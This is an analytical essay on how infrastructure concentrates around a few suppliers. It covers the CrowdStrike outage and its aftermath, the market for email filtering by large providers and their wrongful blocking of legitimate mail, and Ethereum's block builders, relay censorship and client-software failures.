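Moving security software out of the kernel should make crashes less serious, but it could also concentrate control further. Microsoft sells endpoint security itself, and the research firm IDC ranked it first in that market in 2024, with a little over a quarter of sales. If its rivals leave the kernel, they will depend on Microsoft to tell them what is happening on the machine. They would need a guarantee that Microsoft's own product gets no better information than theirs.

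### Who pays for a vendor's mistake

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights after the update and put its losses at $500 million. It sued CrowdStrike in Fulton County, Georgia, on 25 October 2024. Delta says it had turned off automatic updates and that CrowdStrike sent the file anyway, without testing it properly. CrowdStrike blames Delta's slow recovery on the airline's ageing systems, noting that other airlines resumed normal flights sooner. In May 2025 a judge allowed Delta to pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass.

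CrowdStrike's lawyers have said its contract with Delta limits its liability to less than $10 million. If that limit holds, CrowdStrike would owe less than 2% of the loss Delta claims. Customers who accept such terms are in effect insuring their vendor against its own mistakes, which creates the same moral hazard as when Aave's treasury paid for Chaos Labs' error.

A finding of gross negligence in Delta's case against CrowdStrike might let the airline recover more than the contract allows. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a legal note from CrowdStrike's accounts reproduced on edgar.tools, describes losses from the lawsuits and inquiries over the outage as reasonably possible but impossible to estimate.

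### Did customers leave?

In its annual report for the year to January 2026, CrowdStrike said that some customers had ended contracts or chosen not to renew them because of the outage, and that others had put off buying. Its growth slowed and then recovered.

| Period | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2025 | $3.95 billion | 29% |
| Year to January 2026 | $4.81 billion | 22% |
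| Quarter to July 2026 | $1.47 billion | 26% |
| Quarter to October 2026 | $1.58 billion | 28% |

The two quarterly rows come from CrowdStrike's *Current Report* (2026) and secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026), a summary of a company filing. Growth was already slowing before the outage, so the outage can't account for the whole dip.

Retention figures are a more direct test. Net retention compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year ago, counting those who left as zero. CrowdStrike's was 112% in January 2025 and 115% a year later. But net retention can stay high even when customers leave. If ten customers each pay $100 and one leaves, the figure still reaches 115% if the other nine raise their spending by about 28%.

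Gross retention avoids this by counting only losses. CrowdStrike told investors in late 2024 that its gross retention rate was about 97%, down less than half a percentage point. The annual report calls the rate "high", and in August 2026 the finance chief said that both gross and net retention had increased.

Early figures of this kind were weak evidence of loyalty, because contracts generally last one to three years. A customer who signed for three years in June 2024 would still be under contract today, even if it wanted to leave. CrowdStrike also offered compensation that included discounts, extra modules (add-on products), flexible payment terms and longer subscriptions. The longer subscriptions will have delayed some decisions further. But by October 2026, every one-year or two-year contract from before the outage had reached its original end date, so the recent figures reflect many real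 decisions to stay.

### Why they stayed

The work of switching vendors is part of the reason. To replace the sensor, a company has to test the new one against its other software, remove the old one from every machine and retrain its staff. CrowdStrike says in its annual report that buyers often need considerable time to evaluate and test Falcon before committing to it, and a rival's product would presumably take as long.

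The compensation may have made leaving harder, because some of it consisted of more CrowdStrike software. In July 2026, 51% of subscription customers had six or more modules, and a customer that uses six has to find up to six replacements if it leaves. Customers on Falcon Flex, a contract under which they commit to a total spend and then choose modules, accounted for $2.29 billion of the company's $5.84 billion in annual recurring revenue, or about 39%.

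Yet switching costs can't explain why new customers kept joining CrowdStrike. Most large companies already have some kind of endpoint security, so they usually face those costs when they move to CrowdStrike. The company reported record new business from first-time customers in the quarter to July 2026, and those customers chose it knowing about the outage.

Customers who kept Falcon may simply think it is good at stopping attacks. Preventing a single serious break-in could outweigh the harm from the 2024 outage. Most of the evidence that Falcon stops attacks comes from CrowdStrike, but customers with large security departments can judge for themselves.

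The third possibility is that no rival looked safer. Security products for Windows commonly use the kernel, so another vendor could make the same kind of mistake. CrowdStrike had at least found its fault, published an account of it and changed its process. A customer who left might have moved to a company that had never checked for the same weakness.

Demand across the market has also grown. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, credited the August results partly to "the Mythos moment", when Anthropic's model made businesses more worried about AI attacks. A vendor in a growing market can sell more every year while losing share to rivals, so revenue alone doesn't show whether customers preferred CrowdStrike.

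High retention is weak evidence of lock-in. Stronger evidence would be a group of customers who wanted to leave, had no discount and renewed at a higher price. Lock-in could also be worse for a protocol, because a rollup's operator chooses the screener while its users bear much of the harm from the screener's errors. The companies that suffered in July 2024 could choose their next supplier themselves.

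### A bigger vendor

On 23 November 2026, CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler, which inspects traffic between companies' users, devices and applications, for about $43.9 billion in shares. BNN Bloomberg's *CrowdStrike snaps up Zscaler in US$44B deal as cyber threats mount* (2026) calls it the biggest cybersecurity acquisition on record. *CrowdStrike To Acquire Zscaler In $43.9B Blockbuster Cybersecurity Deal* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the companies expect to complete the deal between August 2027 and January 2028.

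More than 2,000 organisations use both companies' products. They now have one supplier monitoring their machines and another monitoring their connections, so either might catch what the other misses. After the deal they will have a single supplier, and CrowdStrike plans to train its security models on the combined data. Kurtz described the goal as "a single control plane" for deploying and controlling AI. That should make attacks easier to trace from one machine to the next, but it also brings the risk Nottingham described, that one bad change could reach everything.

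### The monoculture argument of 2003

Two decades earlier, in September 2003, Dan Geer and six other security specialists had warned of this danger in *CyberInsecurity*, a paper about Microsoft's dominance of personal computing. They compared the world's computers to a field planted with a single crop. Nearly all of them ran Windows and so had the same flaws, so a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) could infect almost any computer it reached. They also thought the market wouldn't correct the problem, because Microsoft tied its products together in ways that kept customers from leaving. They proposed that no operating system run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry or in government.

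A trade association whose members included Microsoft's competitors sponsored the paper. Geer lost his job at @stake, a security firm that did work for Microsoft, when the paper came out. Neither fact affects whether the paper's argument is right.

Critics, including the firewall designer Marcus Ranum, rejected it. A common reply was that standardisation makes defence cheaper, because staff need to learn only one system and the vendor can fix a flaw everywhere with one patch. The worms of 2003 partly support this. Slammer, which spread around the world within minutes that January, used a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. Too few people had installed the patch, and automatic updates were an obvious remedy.

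CrowdStrike's failure came through that remedy. Fast automatic patching works well against flaws the vendor already knows about, but it spreads a faulty update just as fast. The proposed market-share limit of one half wouldn't have helped either, since CrowdStrike's file crashed less than 1% of Windows machines. The harm depended on how many essential services relied on those machines, which market share doesn't measure.

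Whether a second product is worth having depends on how much worse it is to lose every machine than to lose half. Suppose each product has an independent 1% chance per year of an update that crashes every machine running it. A company that runs one product everywhere has a 1% chance of losing every machine. If it puts a second product on half of them, the chance of losing everything falls to 0.01%, but the chance of losing half rises to about 2%. The expected number of crashed machines is the same. The split is still worthwhile for a hospital that could keep its emergency department open with half its computers, if the benefit exceeds the cost of running two systems.

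The same split can make theft more likely. If each product instead has a 1% chance of a blind spot that lets a thief in, the company now has about a 2% chance of having at least one, which is enough for a thief who needs to get into only one machine. Separate products therefore protect a protocol's availability better than its money, unless the protocol requires an attacker to get past both. Ethereum's users have tried diversity on a large scale with the software that runs its nodes.

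Staged releases are a form of diversity that takes less work. Every machine runs the same product, so staff have only one system to learn, but the machines receive new versions at different times. This would have contained most of the damage from the 19 July update, though it wouldn't have stopped Slammer, which attacked a flaw that was already widespread.

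## Email filtering and control of an open protocol

People who send email can't replace the filter that screens it, because the recipient's provider runs that filter, whereas a company that distrusts CrowdStrike can switch to another product with some expense and effort. Email filtering also illustrates the concern about AI more directly than the failures at Cloudflare and CrowdStrike, because providers now use trained models to help decide which messages get through, and these models sometimes misclassify messages.

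### From the sender's server to the inbox

Anyone can run a mail server. The owner of a domain publishes an MX record in the domain name system to say which server receives its mail. The sender's server looks up that record, connects and hands over the message using SMTP, the protocol for moving mail. SMTP lets the receiving server refuse the message. If the server accepts it, the recipient's provider can still put it in the spam folder or quarantine it.

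The provider first checks who sent the message, using three standards:

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets a domain's owner list the servers that may send mail for it.
- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a cryptographic signature that shows which domain signed the message and whether anyone has altered it since.
- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) checks that the visible From address matches a domain that passed SPF or DKIM, and lets the owner ask receivers to quarantine or reject mail that fails.

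These checks don't show whether the recipient wants the message. A spammer can register a domain and pass all three, so providers also track the reputation of each domain and each IP address (a server's numerical address), including how often recipients have reported its mail as spam. Providers are cautious about a new server because it has no history.

Trained models then classify the remaining mail. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* describes a language model, trained on phishing, malware and spam, that blocks 20% more spam than before and reviews 1,000 times more user reports each day. A second model supervises the others when they flag a risky message. Google thus owns every layer of the stack at Gmail, from the data to the permission to act. Twilio, which sends email for businesses, says that each large provider's algorithms are proprietary and that providers often reach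 different verdicts.

### How many companies receive the mail

*Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, UC San Diego, 2021) followed 93,538 consistently popular domains from 2017 to 2021. The share that used the top five companies for email rose from 40.1% to 49.0%. Google's share grew from 26.2% to 28.5% and Microsoft's from 7.9% to 10.8%, while the share of domains running their own mail servers fell from 11.7% to 7.9%. More than a quarter of the domains that gave up their own servers moved to Google or Microsoft.

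Two of the top five, Proofpoint and Mimecast, mainly sell filtering. They receive a customer's mail, remove what looks dangerous and forward the rest to the customer's own server. An organisation can therefore run its own server while another company decides which mail is safe to deliver.

The newest figures come from Berezin's daily count for a marketing firm, reported in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*. On 18 July 2026, Google received mail for 21.8% of the popular domains that accept it, and Microsoft for 16.8%. The next largest named provider, Proofpoint, had 1.9%. The share of domains with their own servers had fallen from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4%.

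The figures from the two studies don't form one series. Berezin identifies the provider from the name of the receiving server, a method that Liu and colleagues showed can mislead. Their own university's record names a ucsd.edu server, but the address behind it belongs to Proofpoint. Berezin's 22.4% is therefore probably too high, and he acknowledges the problem. Both studies found the same decline, which is more reliable than either study's estimate of the level.

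Berezin counts domains rather than users, so gmail.com counts the same as a small club's domain. By this count, Google and Microsoft contribute about 0.076 to the Herfindahl index, and the other providers are too small to add much. That is the score of a market with about 13 equal suppliers, which most people would call competitive. But UC San Diego's article cited estimates of 1.5 billion Gmail users and 400 million Outlook users in 2021, and a shop that sells to the public needs its email to reach them.

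Measurements of actual messages show more concentration in one part of the route. *Understanding and Characterizing Intermediate Paths of Email Delivery*, by Li, Lu and colleagues, examines mail that arrived in 2024 at Coremail, a large Chinese provider. It covers the servers that handle a message between the sender and the last outgoing server, such as those run by hosting companies and security filtering services. Microsoft took part in about 70% of these paths, and the concentration index was 0.40, equivalent to 2.5 equal suppliers. The 70% doesn't describe email as a whole, because the researchers removed spam and any message without a complete intermediate path, which left 105 million of the 2.4 billion messages.

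Li and colleagues also describe how attackers exploited trust between big suppliers. From January 2024, attackers sent forged messages through Microsoft's Exchange servers to Proofpoint, a filtering service that trusted Microsoft's addresses. Proofpoint passed on an average of 3 million of these messages a day as its customers' own outgoing mail. A receiving filter that trusted those customers was unlikely to block the messages.

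### The rules for bulk senders

Google and Yahoo began setting conditions for organisations that send a lot of email in February 2024, and Microsoft followed in May 2025. The conditions below come from Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* and Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*.

| | Gmail | Outlook.com |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Domains that send about 5,000 messages in 24 hours to personal accounts, even once | Domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to consumer accounts |
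| Authentication | SPF and DKIM, plus a DMARC record and a matching From address | The same |
| Penalty for failing authentication | Spam folder, or temporary or permanent rejection | Junk folder, then possible rejection |

Yahoo is vaguer about numbers. According to Mailgun, another company that sends mail for businesses, Marcel Becker of Yahoo says that any organisation regularly sending mass messages should consider itself a bulk sender.

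A charity that emailed 5,000 Gmail users once, after an earthquake, would permanently count as a bulk sender, because Google never removes the label. Google requires bulk senders to include a one-click way to unsubscribe in marketing mail. It also tells them to keep spam reports below 0.1% and never let them reach 0.3%, which is 15 reports for a mailing of 5,000. Mail from a sender above that limit is more likely to miss the inbox, and Google won't help with the sender's delivery problems until the rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven consecutive days.

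Enforcement was gentle at first, but Google has been stepping up temporary and permanent rejections since November 2025. Microsoft's pages are inconsistent about whether it already rejects failing mail. Its *Postmaster* page still said in August 2026 that such mail would go to the junk folder and that rejection would follow "shortly", while *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* describes rejection as current practice.

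One sender's report supports the second page. In March 2026, kho_dxc, a contractor for a public service that sends 20,000 to 25,000 notifications a day, reported that many messages had bounced (*Failed to send emails to outlook/hotmail recipients, returns error 550 5.7.515*, 2026). The messages had passed SPF and DMARC but failed DKIM. DMARC itself requires only one matching pass, from either SPF or DKIM, but Microsoft and Google require both to pass, so a sender can satisfy the standard and still fail the receivers' test.

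None of this changed SMTP or needed a vote at a standards body. The rules formally cover only mail to the providers' own consumer accounts, but few organisations would keep a separate system for customers with Gmail addresses, so in practice most change how they send all their mail. The City of Montreal's *Changes at Gmail and Yahoo starting from February 1st, 2024* recommended that all senders follow the practices, whatever their volume.

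In Berezin's data, the number of domains with DMARC records jumped visibly after the 2024 rules. By July 2026, 458,467 domains had one, but only 46.9% of them asked receivers to quarantine or reject all mail that fails DMARC checks. The most common record, identical on 58,064 domains, requests no action. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft accept that setting, and many domain owners evidently did only what these companies required. If the three companies required a stricter setting next year, a large part of the internet would probably adopt it.

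### What large providers do better

Email needs filters, and large providers have an advantage in running them. If a criminal sends one phishing message to each of 10,000 small mail servers, each operator sees a single odd message. If the same 10,000 messages go to one large provider, it can see that they form a campaign, and the first few spam reports can protect the other recipients. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* says Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute and more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. If those figures describe the same traffic, up to 10,000 unwanted messages a minute still get through, or about 14 million a day. A filter that blocked 99% would let through ten times as many.

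Large receivers also got senders to authenticate their mail, which a standards body couldn't do alone. A provider with 1,000 users that refused unauthenticated mail would lose mail, because hardly any sender would change its systems for so few people, but senders do change them for Gmail. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports that an earlier, milder requirement cut the unauthenticated messages Gmail users received by 75%. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports that after the 2024 rules, Google counted a further 65% reduction, or 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders following good security practice.

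Google produced these numbers, and Valimail sells authentication services. The numbers also measure unauthenticated messages, not successful frauds. Criminals can authenticate their messages too, so fraud has probably fallen by less. Even so, a change this large in one year is a substantial benefit, and it makes a well-known company's address harder to forge.

A newer example shows both how a large provider can protect its customers and how much they depend on its decisions. Park, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *They Will See Johnny's Message*, measured which mail servers accept encryption that should withstand future quantum computers. A spy can record messages today and decrypt them once such a computer exists. In mid-September 2026, 168,438 of the domains they tested could receive mail this way, and Google accounted for about 87% of them, or roughly 147,000. Those domains got the protection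 because one company switched it on, and most of their owners presumably did nothing. None of the Microsoft servers measured supported it, including those that receive mail for the American agency that standardised the new encryption.

### Legitimate mail that didn't arrive

The 99.9% figure doesn't count wanted mail that Gmail blocks by mistake, so a filter that blocked everything would score 100%. Without a published rate for this kind of error, the evidence consists of incidents and complaints. Much of the 2026 evidence concerns Microsoft.

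On 5 February an updated rule for spotting suspicious links began to quarantine legitimate messages in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations. Microsoft's *Exchange Online Service Health Incident* (2026) says the incident lasted until 12 February, when the last messages had been released. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* reported that the process for unblocking messages had also failed during the incident. It added that in May 2025 a Microsoft machine-learning model had marked mail from Gmail as spam.

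Outlook.com, Microsoft's consumer email service, had a separate problem. In *Microsoft contact*, posted on 21 January to a public mailing list for network operators, Levinson (2026) asked whether anyone knew somebody at Microsoft. His company had been unable to reach its users at Hotmail and Outlook.com addresses for two days, and the error messages cited the reputation of its IP address. By late February the problem was widespread. Slashdot's *Emails To Outlook.com Rejected By Faulty Or Overzealous Blocking Rules* lists invoices, notifications and authentication emails among the blocked messages. Microsoft acknowledged an issue that could cause it to reject mail from certain IP addresses at higher rates. SparkPost's *Microsoft Mail Delivery Delays and Temporary Rejections* (2026) calls the problem industry-wide and reports that Microsoft made changes on the night of 26 February that should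 have fixed most of it.

A business as large as SparkPost could offer to escalate its customers' cases with Microsoft, but small operators have a harder time. In the comments on ISPreview's *Microsoft Domain Blacklist Causes Email Problems for UK ISP Zen Internet* (2026), a man named Phil wrote that he had run a mail server at home for years when a friend stopped receiving his messages. He had set up SPF and DMARC, and his address was on no other blocklist. After several attempts he persuaded Microsoft to unblock it, but a month or two later Microsoft blocked it again, and the cycle repeated.

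*IP 208.122.213.26 blocked S3150* (Tolenaar, May 2026) describes a similar block on a small community platform that passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Following the published rules was not enough to prevent the block. Tolenaar had used Microsoft's delisting tool repeatedly for a week, with two contact addresses, but never received the confirmation email it was supposed to send. Microsoft warns on its appeal form that submitting it doesn't guarantee delivery. Google lets bulk senders escalate a problem only if they already meet every requirement, and its FAQ describes no escalation route for small senders.

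Forwarding causes another kind of error. When a club forwards mail from its own address to a member's Outlook account, the message arrives from a server that isn't on the original sender's SPF list. If the club's server also changes the message, for example by adding a footer, the DKIM signature breaks too. Google exempts forwarded mail from its rule on matching From addresses. Microsoft announced its rules in *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (Puneeth, 2025). A commenter on the post complained that the rules were stopping forwarded mail from trusted companies and that email providers had trouble reaching the right people at Microsoft.

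These complaints can't show how common wrongful blocking is, because people whose mail arrives don't post on forums and spammers also claim to be innocent. They are better evidence about appeals, because operators who had followed the rules were pleading in public for a contact, which a working appeals process would have made unnecessary. Berezin advises small operators to try Microsoft's form, and says that it sometimes gets no reply or a canned one but that Microsoft does delist small senders when it works.

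Errors usually do less damage in email than on a blockchain. A sender who gets a rejection notice can telephone or try another address, while a borrower can't undo a liquidation. The big filters also differ, so an error at Microsoft doesn't stop mail to Gmail. But if a sender's customer uses Outlook.com, only Microsoft can deliver to that mailbox. The customer also puts little pressure on Microsoft, because people rarely notice an email they never received.

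### Why an open standard wasn't enough

Nottingham uses email as his example of federation, a design in which independent providers connect to form one service. SMTP succeeded at this in the narrow sense that it needs no central server. But defending against spam made running a server much more work, so owners handed the job to specialists. Each receiver also sets its own test for spam. If a large provider rejects a small one's mail, the small one loses contact with a large share of its correspondents and has "little recourse". If the small provider blocks the large one in return, it mostly hurts its own users.

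A standard can define how two servers exchange messages but can't force either one to accept them. Nottingham gives the chat protocol XMPP as a starker example. It also lets independent providers connect, but many of the largest operators didn't let their users message people on other services.

He is sceptical of several remedies that engineers favour. Federation makes decentralisation possible but doesn't by itself produce it. Blockchains spread the operation of a system across many parties, but control of its design and shared software can stay centralised. His example is Ethereum's "merge", an upgrade that addressed environmental concerns. It depended on community-wide coordination and governance, which most people considered benign but which he still counts as centralised. Requiring every new standard to include a review of its centralisation risks would probably achieve little, because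 the causes are largely economic and engineers seldom have the information to judge them. Refusing to publish a standard doesn't stop a company from building a centralised service. Oversight by a body that represents everyone affected can work for a narrow function, such as managing domain names, but such a body is hard to set up, and the companies it oversees may capture it.

Nottingham is more hopeful about making it easy to switch providers, and about laws that require services to work together. Email already does fairly well on both. A business with its own domain can leave Google by changing its MX record and moving its old mail, though a person with a gmail.com address has to give up the address. But switching providers changes only who filters incoming mail. If Microsoft rejects a small operator's messages, being able to switch doesn't help the operator, because its recipients are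 the ones who would have to move.

A law requiring services to connect wouldn't help that operator much either, since Outlook.com already accepts mail from strangers in principle. Requiring providers to give a specific reason for each block, and to have a person answer appeals within a few days, would address blocked senders' complaints more directly. Spammers would use the reasons to adjust their methods and would flood the appeals process, so the requirement might have to cover only senders that pass authentication and draw few spam complaints at first. Tolenaar's platform, which sent few messages and passed every check, would probably have qualified.

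## Ethereum's block suppliers and node software

A small mail operator that Outlook.com rejects has no other way to reach an Outlook.com mailbox. If one Ethereum block supplier refuses a transaction, the sender has a better chance, because 12 seconds later someone else decides whether to include it. This role rotates among validators, who each lock up at least 32 ether (ETH) as a deposit, or stake. For every 12-second slot, the protocol picks a validator at random to propose a block, which is a batch of transactions, and the others vote on it. Once validators with two thirds of the stake have backed a block in two successive rounds of voting, it is final, meaning that everyone treats it as irreversible. This normally takes about 13 minutes.

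Ethereum has hundreds of thousands of validators, but most get their blocks from a few companies and run one of a handful of programs. Nearly all of this is ordinary software, so the case is weak evidence of how often AI models make mistakes. It is better evidence of how outsourcing concentrates decisions and whether having several suppliers helps when one fails.

### Why validators buy their blocks

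Whoever arranges the transactions in a block can profit from their order. For example, a trader who sees a large purchase coming can buy just before it and sell just after, at the higher price. The profit available from choosing and ordering transactions is called maximal extractable value, or MEV. Capturing it takes fast software and good trading strategies, which a big staking company can afford and a person with one validator at home can't. If the big companies earned more, they would gradually own a larger share of the stake.

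Proposer-builder separation was meant to prevent this. As *Boost+* (2026) explains, validators auction the right to build their blocks to specialists called builders, and competition among the builders gives small validators access to the same revenue as large ones. The auction runs on MEV-Boost, a free program from the company Flashbots, and works like this:

1. Traders called searchers find profitable combinations of transactions and send them to builders.
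2. Each builder assembles a complete block and sends it, with a bid, to a relay.
3. The relay checks the block and shows the validator only a summary and the bid.
4. The validator signs the best offer, and the relay then releases the block to the network.

Validators and builders need the relay because they don't trust each other. A validator who could read the block in advance might copy its profitable trades, and a builder might promise a payment and never hand over the block. So both trust the relay, a private service outside the protocol's rules.

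Validators adopted the auction system quickly after the Merge, the September 2022 upgrade that replaced Ethereum's miners with validators. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on MEV, cites measurements by Heimbach and colleagues showing that within two months over 85% of blocks came through these auctions, and that validators kept about 90% of the profit. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) puts the increase in staking rewards at more than 60%. At that rate, a validator who would otherwise earn 3% a year could earn about 4.8% by installing one free program. By 2025, over 90% of validators regularly used MEV-Boost, according to another *SoK* (2026), a review of plans to move the auction into the protocol.

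### From many validators to two builders

MEV-Boost helped small validators as intended, but it moved the concentration to the builders. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) found that three builders made 85.9% of blocks from January 2024 to April 2025. In the month after the Merge, the Herfindahl index for the ten largest validators was about 0.10. By the end of the study, the paper's measure of concentration had tripled.

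By April 2026, two builders had roughly the share that three had before. BlockEden.xyz's *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade* (2026) reports that Titan and Beaverbuild together built about 86% of blocks, and the top four builders more than 90%. Those shares imply an index of at least 0.37, equivalent to at most 2.7 equal suppliers. A small number of operators also handled most relay traffic, at least in the early period that Heimbach and colleagues studied.

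Private orders are a large part of the reason. *Boost+* describes how Banana Gun, a popular trading bot, works with Titan. Suppose the public transactions are worth 0.05 ETH to any builder, and one builder also has an exclusive order worth 0.03 ETH. That builder can bid 0.051 ETH, which no rival can match without losing money, and keep 0.029 ETH. Traders want their orders in the next block, so they prefer to send them to the builder that wins most often, which helps it win again. Customers' data can create a similar loop for AI vendors.

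A transaction that the two leading companies refuse can still go into a block made by someone else. Any validator can also stop buying blocks and make its own, though most have no financial reason to. BlockEden.xyz therefore overstates the companies' control when it describes them as deciding "which transactions land on Ethereum".

Some builders have tried to make their power easier to trust. Allen and colleagues report that nearly half of Ethereum's blocks now come from infrastructure that uses trusted computing. This is often special hardware that can prove which program it ran and hide data even from its owner. BuilderNet, which several companies run together, works this way. The hardware can stop an operator from seeing customers' trades, but it doesn't help if the program is wrong.

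On 9 December 2025, BuilderNet produced invalid blocks for about 55 minutes, according to Flashbots' *BuilderNet Incident Report* (2025). Ethereum had just increased its capacity for blobs, the packets of data that rollups post, and a component of BuilderNet's software lacked the update for calculating their price. The problem lasted until engineers from Flashbots, Beaverbuild and Nethermind fixed the software. Running the builder jointly did not prevent the failure, because all the operators used the same code.

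The interruption lasted about 275 slots. BuilderNet landed three blocks, and Flashbots counted only two missed slots, so other suppliers must have filled nearly all the rest. MEV-Boost takes the best valid offer, so a builder that fails loses its sales but barely affects the network. A rollup with one screener at its only entry point has no alternative if that screener fails.

### The sanctions filter

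Builders and relays can cause trouble even when they haven't failed. On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, an Ethereum program that mixes people's funds to hide where they came from. Thieves used it to launder money, and other people used it for privacy. Flashbots and several other relay operators refused blocks containing transactions with the sanctioned addresses. Flashbots' relay delivered most of the outsourced blocks that autumn.

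According to the tracking site MEV Watch, the share of blocks that came through filtering relays peaked at 79% on 21 November 2022, just as MEV-Boost reached most of the network. Validators had installed MEV-Boost because it paid best. They had chosen its best-known relay, which filtered transactions to comply with American sanctions, though few validators had set out to enforce those sanctions.

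A refusal of this sort delays a transaction unless every supplier joins in. If each block refuses it with the same independent probability, then:

average wait = 12 seconds ÷ (1 − share of blocks that refuse)

If 79% of blocks exclude a transaction, its average wait is 57 seconds, and at 99% it is 20 minutes. The transaction is shut out permanently only at 100%. The measured delays were smaller, partly because 79% was one day's peak. *Blockchain Censorship* (Wahrstätter et al., 2023) found that the average wait for a Tornado Cash transaction rose from about 16 seconds in August 2022 to about 29 in November. The extra 13 seconds is a nuisance to someone moving savings, but it can be costly to a borrower rushing to add collateral.

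The filtered share fell below half in February 2023, as validators switched to unfiltered relays or added them to their lists. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

The outcome was fairly good for a system meant to be hard to censor. Nobody kept the transactions out for long, anyone could see the filtering, and validators could respond by changing one setting. But the decline in filtering depended on relay operators willing to run an unprofitable service and accept some legal risk. The delay stayed short because a fifth of blocks remained open, which no rule required.

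### Two repairs and one postponement

Ethereum's developers have proposed a fix for each half of the problem. Enshrined proposer-builder separation would write the auction into the protocol. A builder would deposit funds with the protocol, and once a validator accepted its bid, the builder would owe the payment even if it failed to deliver the block. Neither side would then need a relay, so relay operators could no longer filter blocks.

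The change would do much less to limit the builders' power. A builder with exclusive orders would still win the auction, because it could outbid everyone else. The upgrade mainly removes the middlemen between two dominant builders and their customers, although BlockEden.xyz presents it as the end of the current system.

It is also late. Glamsterdam, the upgrade that contains it, was due in the first half of 2026. In April, Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint #9* (2026) said the work was "trickier than anticipated". On 26 November, developers scheduled the upgrade to activate on Hoodi, a test network, on 15 December, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026). The tentative date for Ethereum itself is 26 January 2027.

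The second proposal, fork-choice enforced inclusion lists (FOCIL), directly targets censorship. In each slot, a random committee of validators would list pending transactions, and validators voting on the block would reject it if it omitted listed transactions without a valid reason. Thiery (2024), in *Fork-Choice enforced Inclusion Lists (FOCIL)*, argued that a committee is harder to bribe or extort because an attacker would have to target several people instead of one. Builders could still arrange blocks for profit, but they would lose the power to exclude people's transactions.

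Bankless quoted a description of the design in which any of 17 randomly chosen participants, the proposer or a committee member, could get a transaction in, "almost certainly within 1-2 slots". The arithmetic supports this even if 90% of validators refuse the transaction. The chance that all 17 refuse it is 0.9 to the 17th power, or about 17%, so it has an 83% chance of getting on a list in the first slot and a 97% chance within two. Without the lists, if 90% of blocks leave it out, its chances of inclusion are 10% and 19%. The real figures would be somewhat worse, because large staking companies each run thousands of validators and would make the same choice for all of them.

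Developers have now put FOCIL off twice. They moved it out of Glamsterdam to keep that upgrade manageable, as Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint #8* (2026) explained in January. By April they had made it the main feature of the next upgrade, Hegotá, but on 3 December they agreed to remove it. Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026) reports that Thiery and Jihoon Song, who had championed FOCIL, led the withdrawal, and that all six teams that write Ethereum's execution software supported it. They called FOCIL too complex and not ready. A final decision is due the following week.

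The developers want to use the time to protect Ethereum's digital signatures against attack. Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, pointed to reports that frontier AI models had found a way for ordinary computers to attack the mathematics behind these signatures. No AI company has confirmed this or published how long an attack would take, and three American security bodies said on 2 December that recent advances posed no immediate or widespread danger. The developers' choice is still defensible, because a thief who could forge signatures could empty accounts, which is much worse than a delay of half a minute. But they have put defending against an AI threat that nobody outside the AI companies can yet assess ahead of the protocol's main protection against its concentrated builders.

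### Node software and its thresholds

The teams that dropped FOCIL write client software, the programs a computer runs to take part in Ethereum. Each node runs an execution client (such as Geth, Nethermind, Besu, Erigon or Reth), which processes transactions, and a consensus client (such as Prysm, Lighthouse or Teku), which handles blocks and votes. Separate teams write the clients in several programming languages from one public specification, and any execution client should work with any consensus client.

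This duplication is meant to keep a bug in one team's client from affecting the whole Ethereum network. How well it works depends on how much stake uses the faulty client, because finality requires votes from two thirds of all stake.

| Stake with the same bug | If the bug stops nodes from voting | If the bug makes nodes accept an invalid block |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one third | Blocks go missing, but the chain still finalises | The others finalise the valid chain |
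| One third to two thirds | Finality halts | The network splits, and neither side can finalise |
| More than two thirds | Finality halts | The invalid chain can become final |

The bottom right-hand case is the most dangerous. An invalid block might create ether from nothing, and exchanges would pay out against it once it was final. If the validators who had voted for the block tried to switch to another chain, the protocol would destroy part of their stake for casting contradictory votes. People would have to decide outside the protocol which chain was the real one.

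### A fault in a fifth of the network

On 4 December 2025, just after an upgrade called Fusaka, nearly every node running Prysm became overloaded. Some other nodes that had fallen behind were sending votes that referred to old blocks. Prysm rebuilt a past state of the whole network to check each vote, and some of its developers' own nodes tried to do this more than 700 times at once. The code had been on test networks for a month without trouble because the fault appears only when the network is large and many validators are out of step.

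The Ethereum Foundation's *Post Fusaka issues summary* reports that the share of validators voting fell from about 97% to 77%, a drop roughly equal to Prysm's share of the network. Prysm's *Mainnet postmortems* puts the low point at 75%. Over about four and a half hours, 248 of 1,344 slots had no block, and validators missed about 382 ETH in rewards.

Finality never stopped, though voting stayed only about eight percentage points above the level it requires. Transactions waited a little longer, but most users wouldn't have noticed. Prysm's developers found that a setting already in the software avoided the problem, and they announced this at 04:34 UTC, nearly two hours after the fault began. By 07:12, more than 95% of validators were voting again.

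A second safeguard had started at about 03:45. Because so many blocks were missing, nodes automatically stopped buying blocks from outside builders and built their own. Validators no longer routinely built blocks, but their software still let them do so in an emergency.

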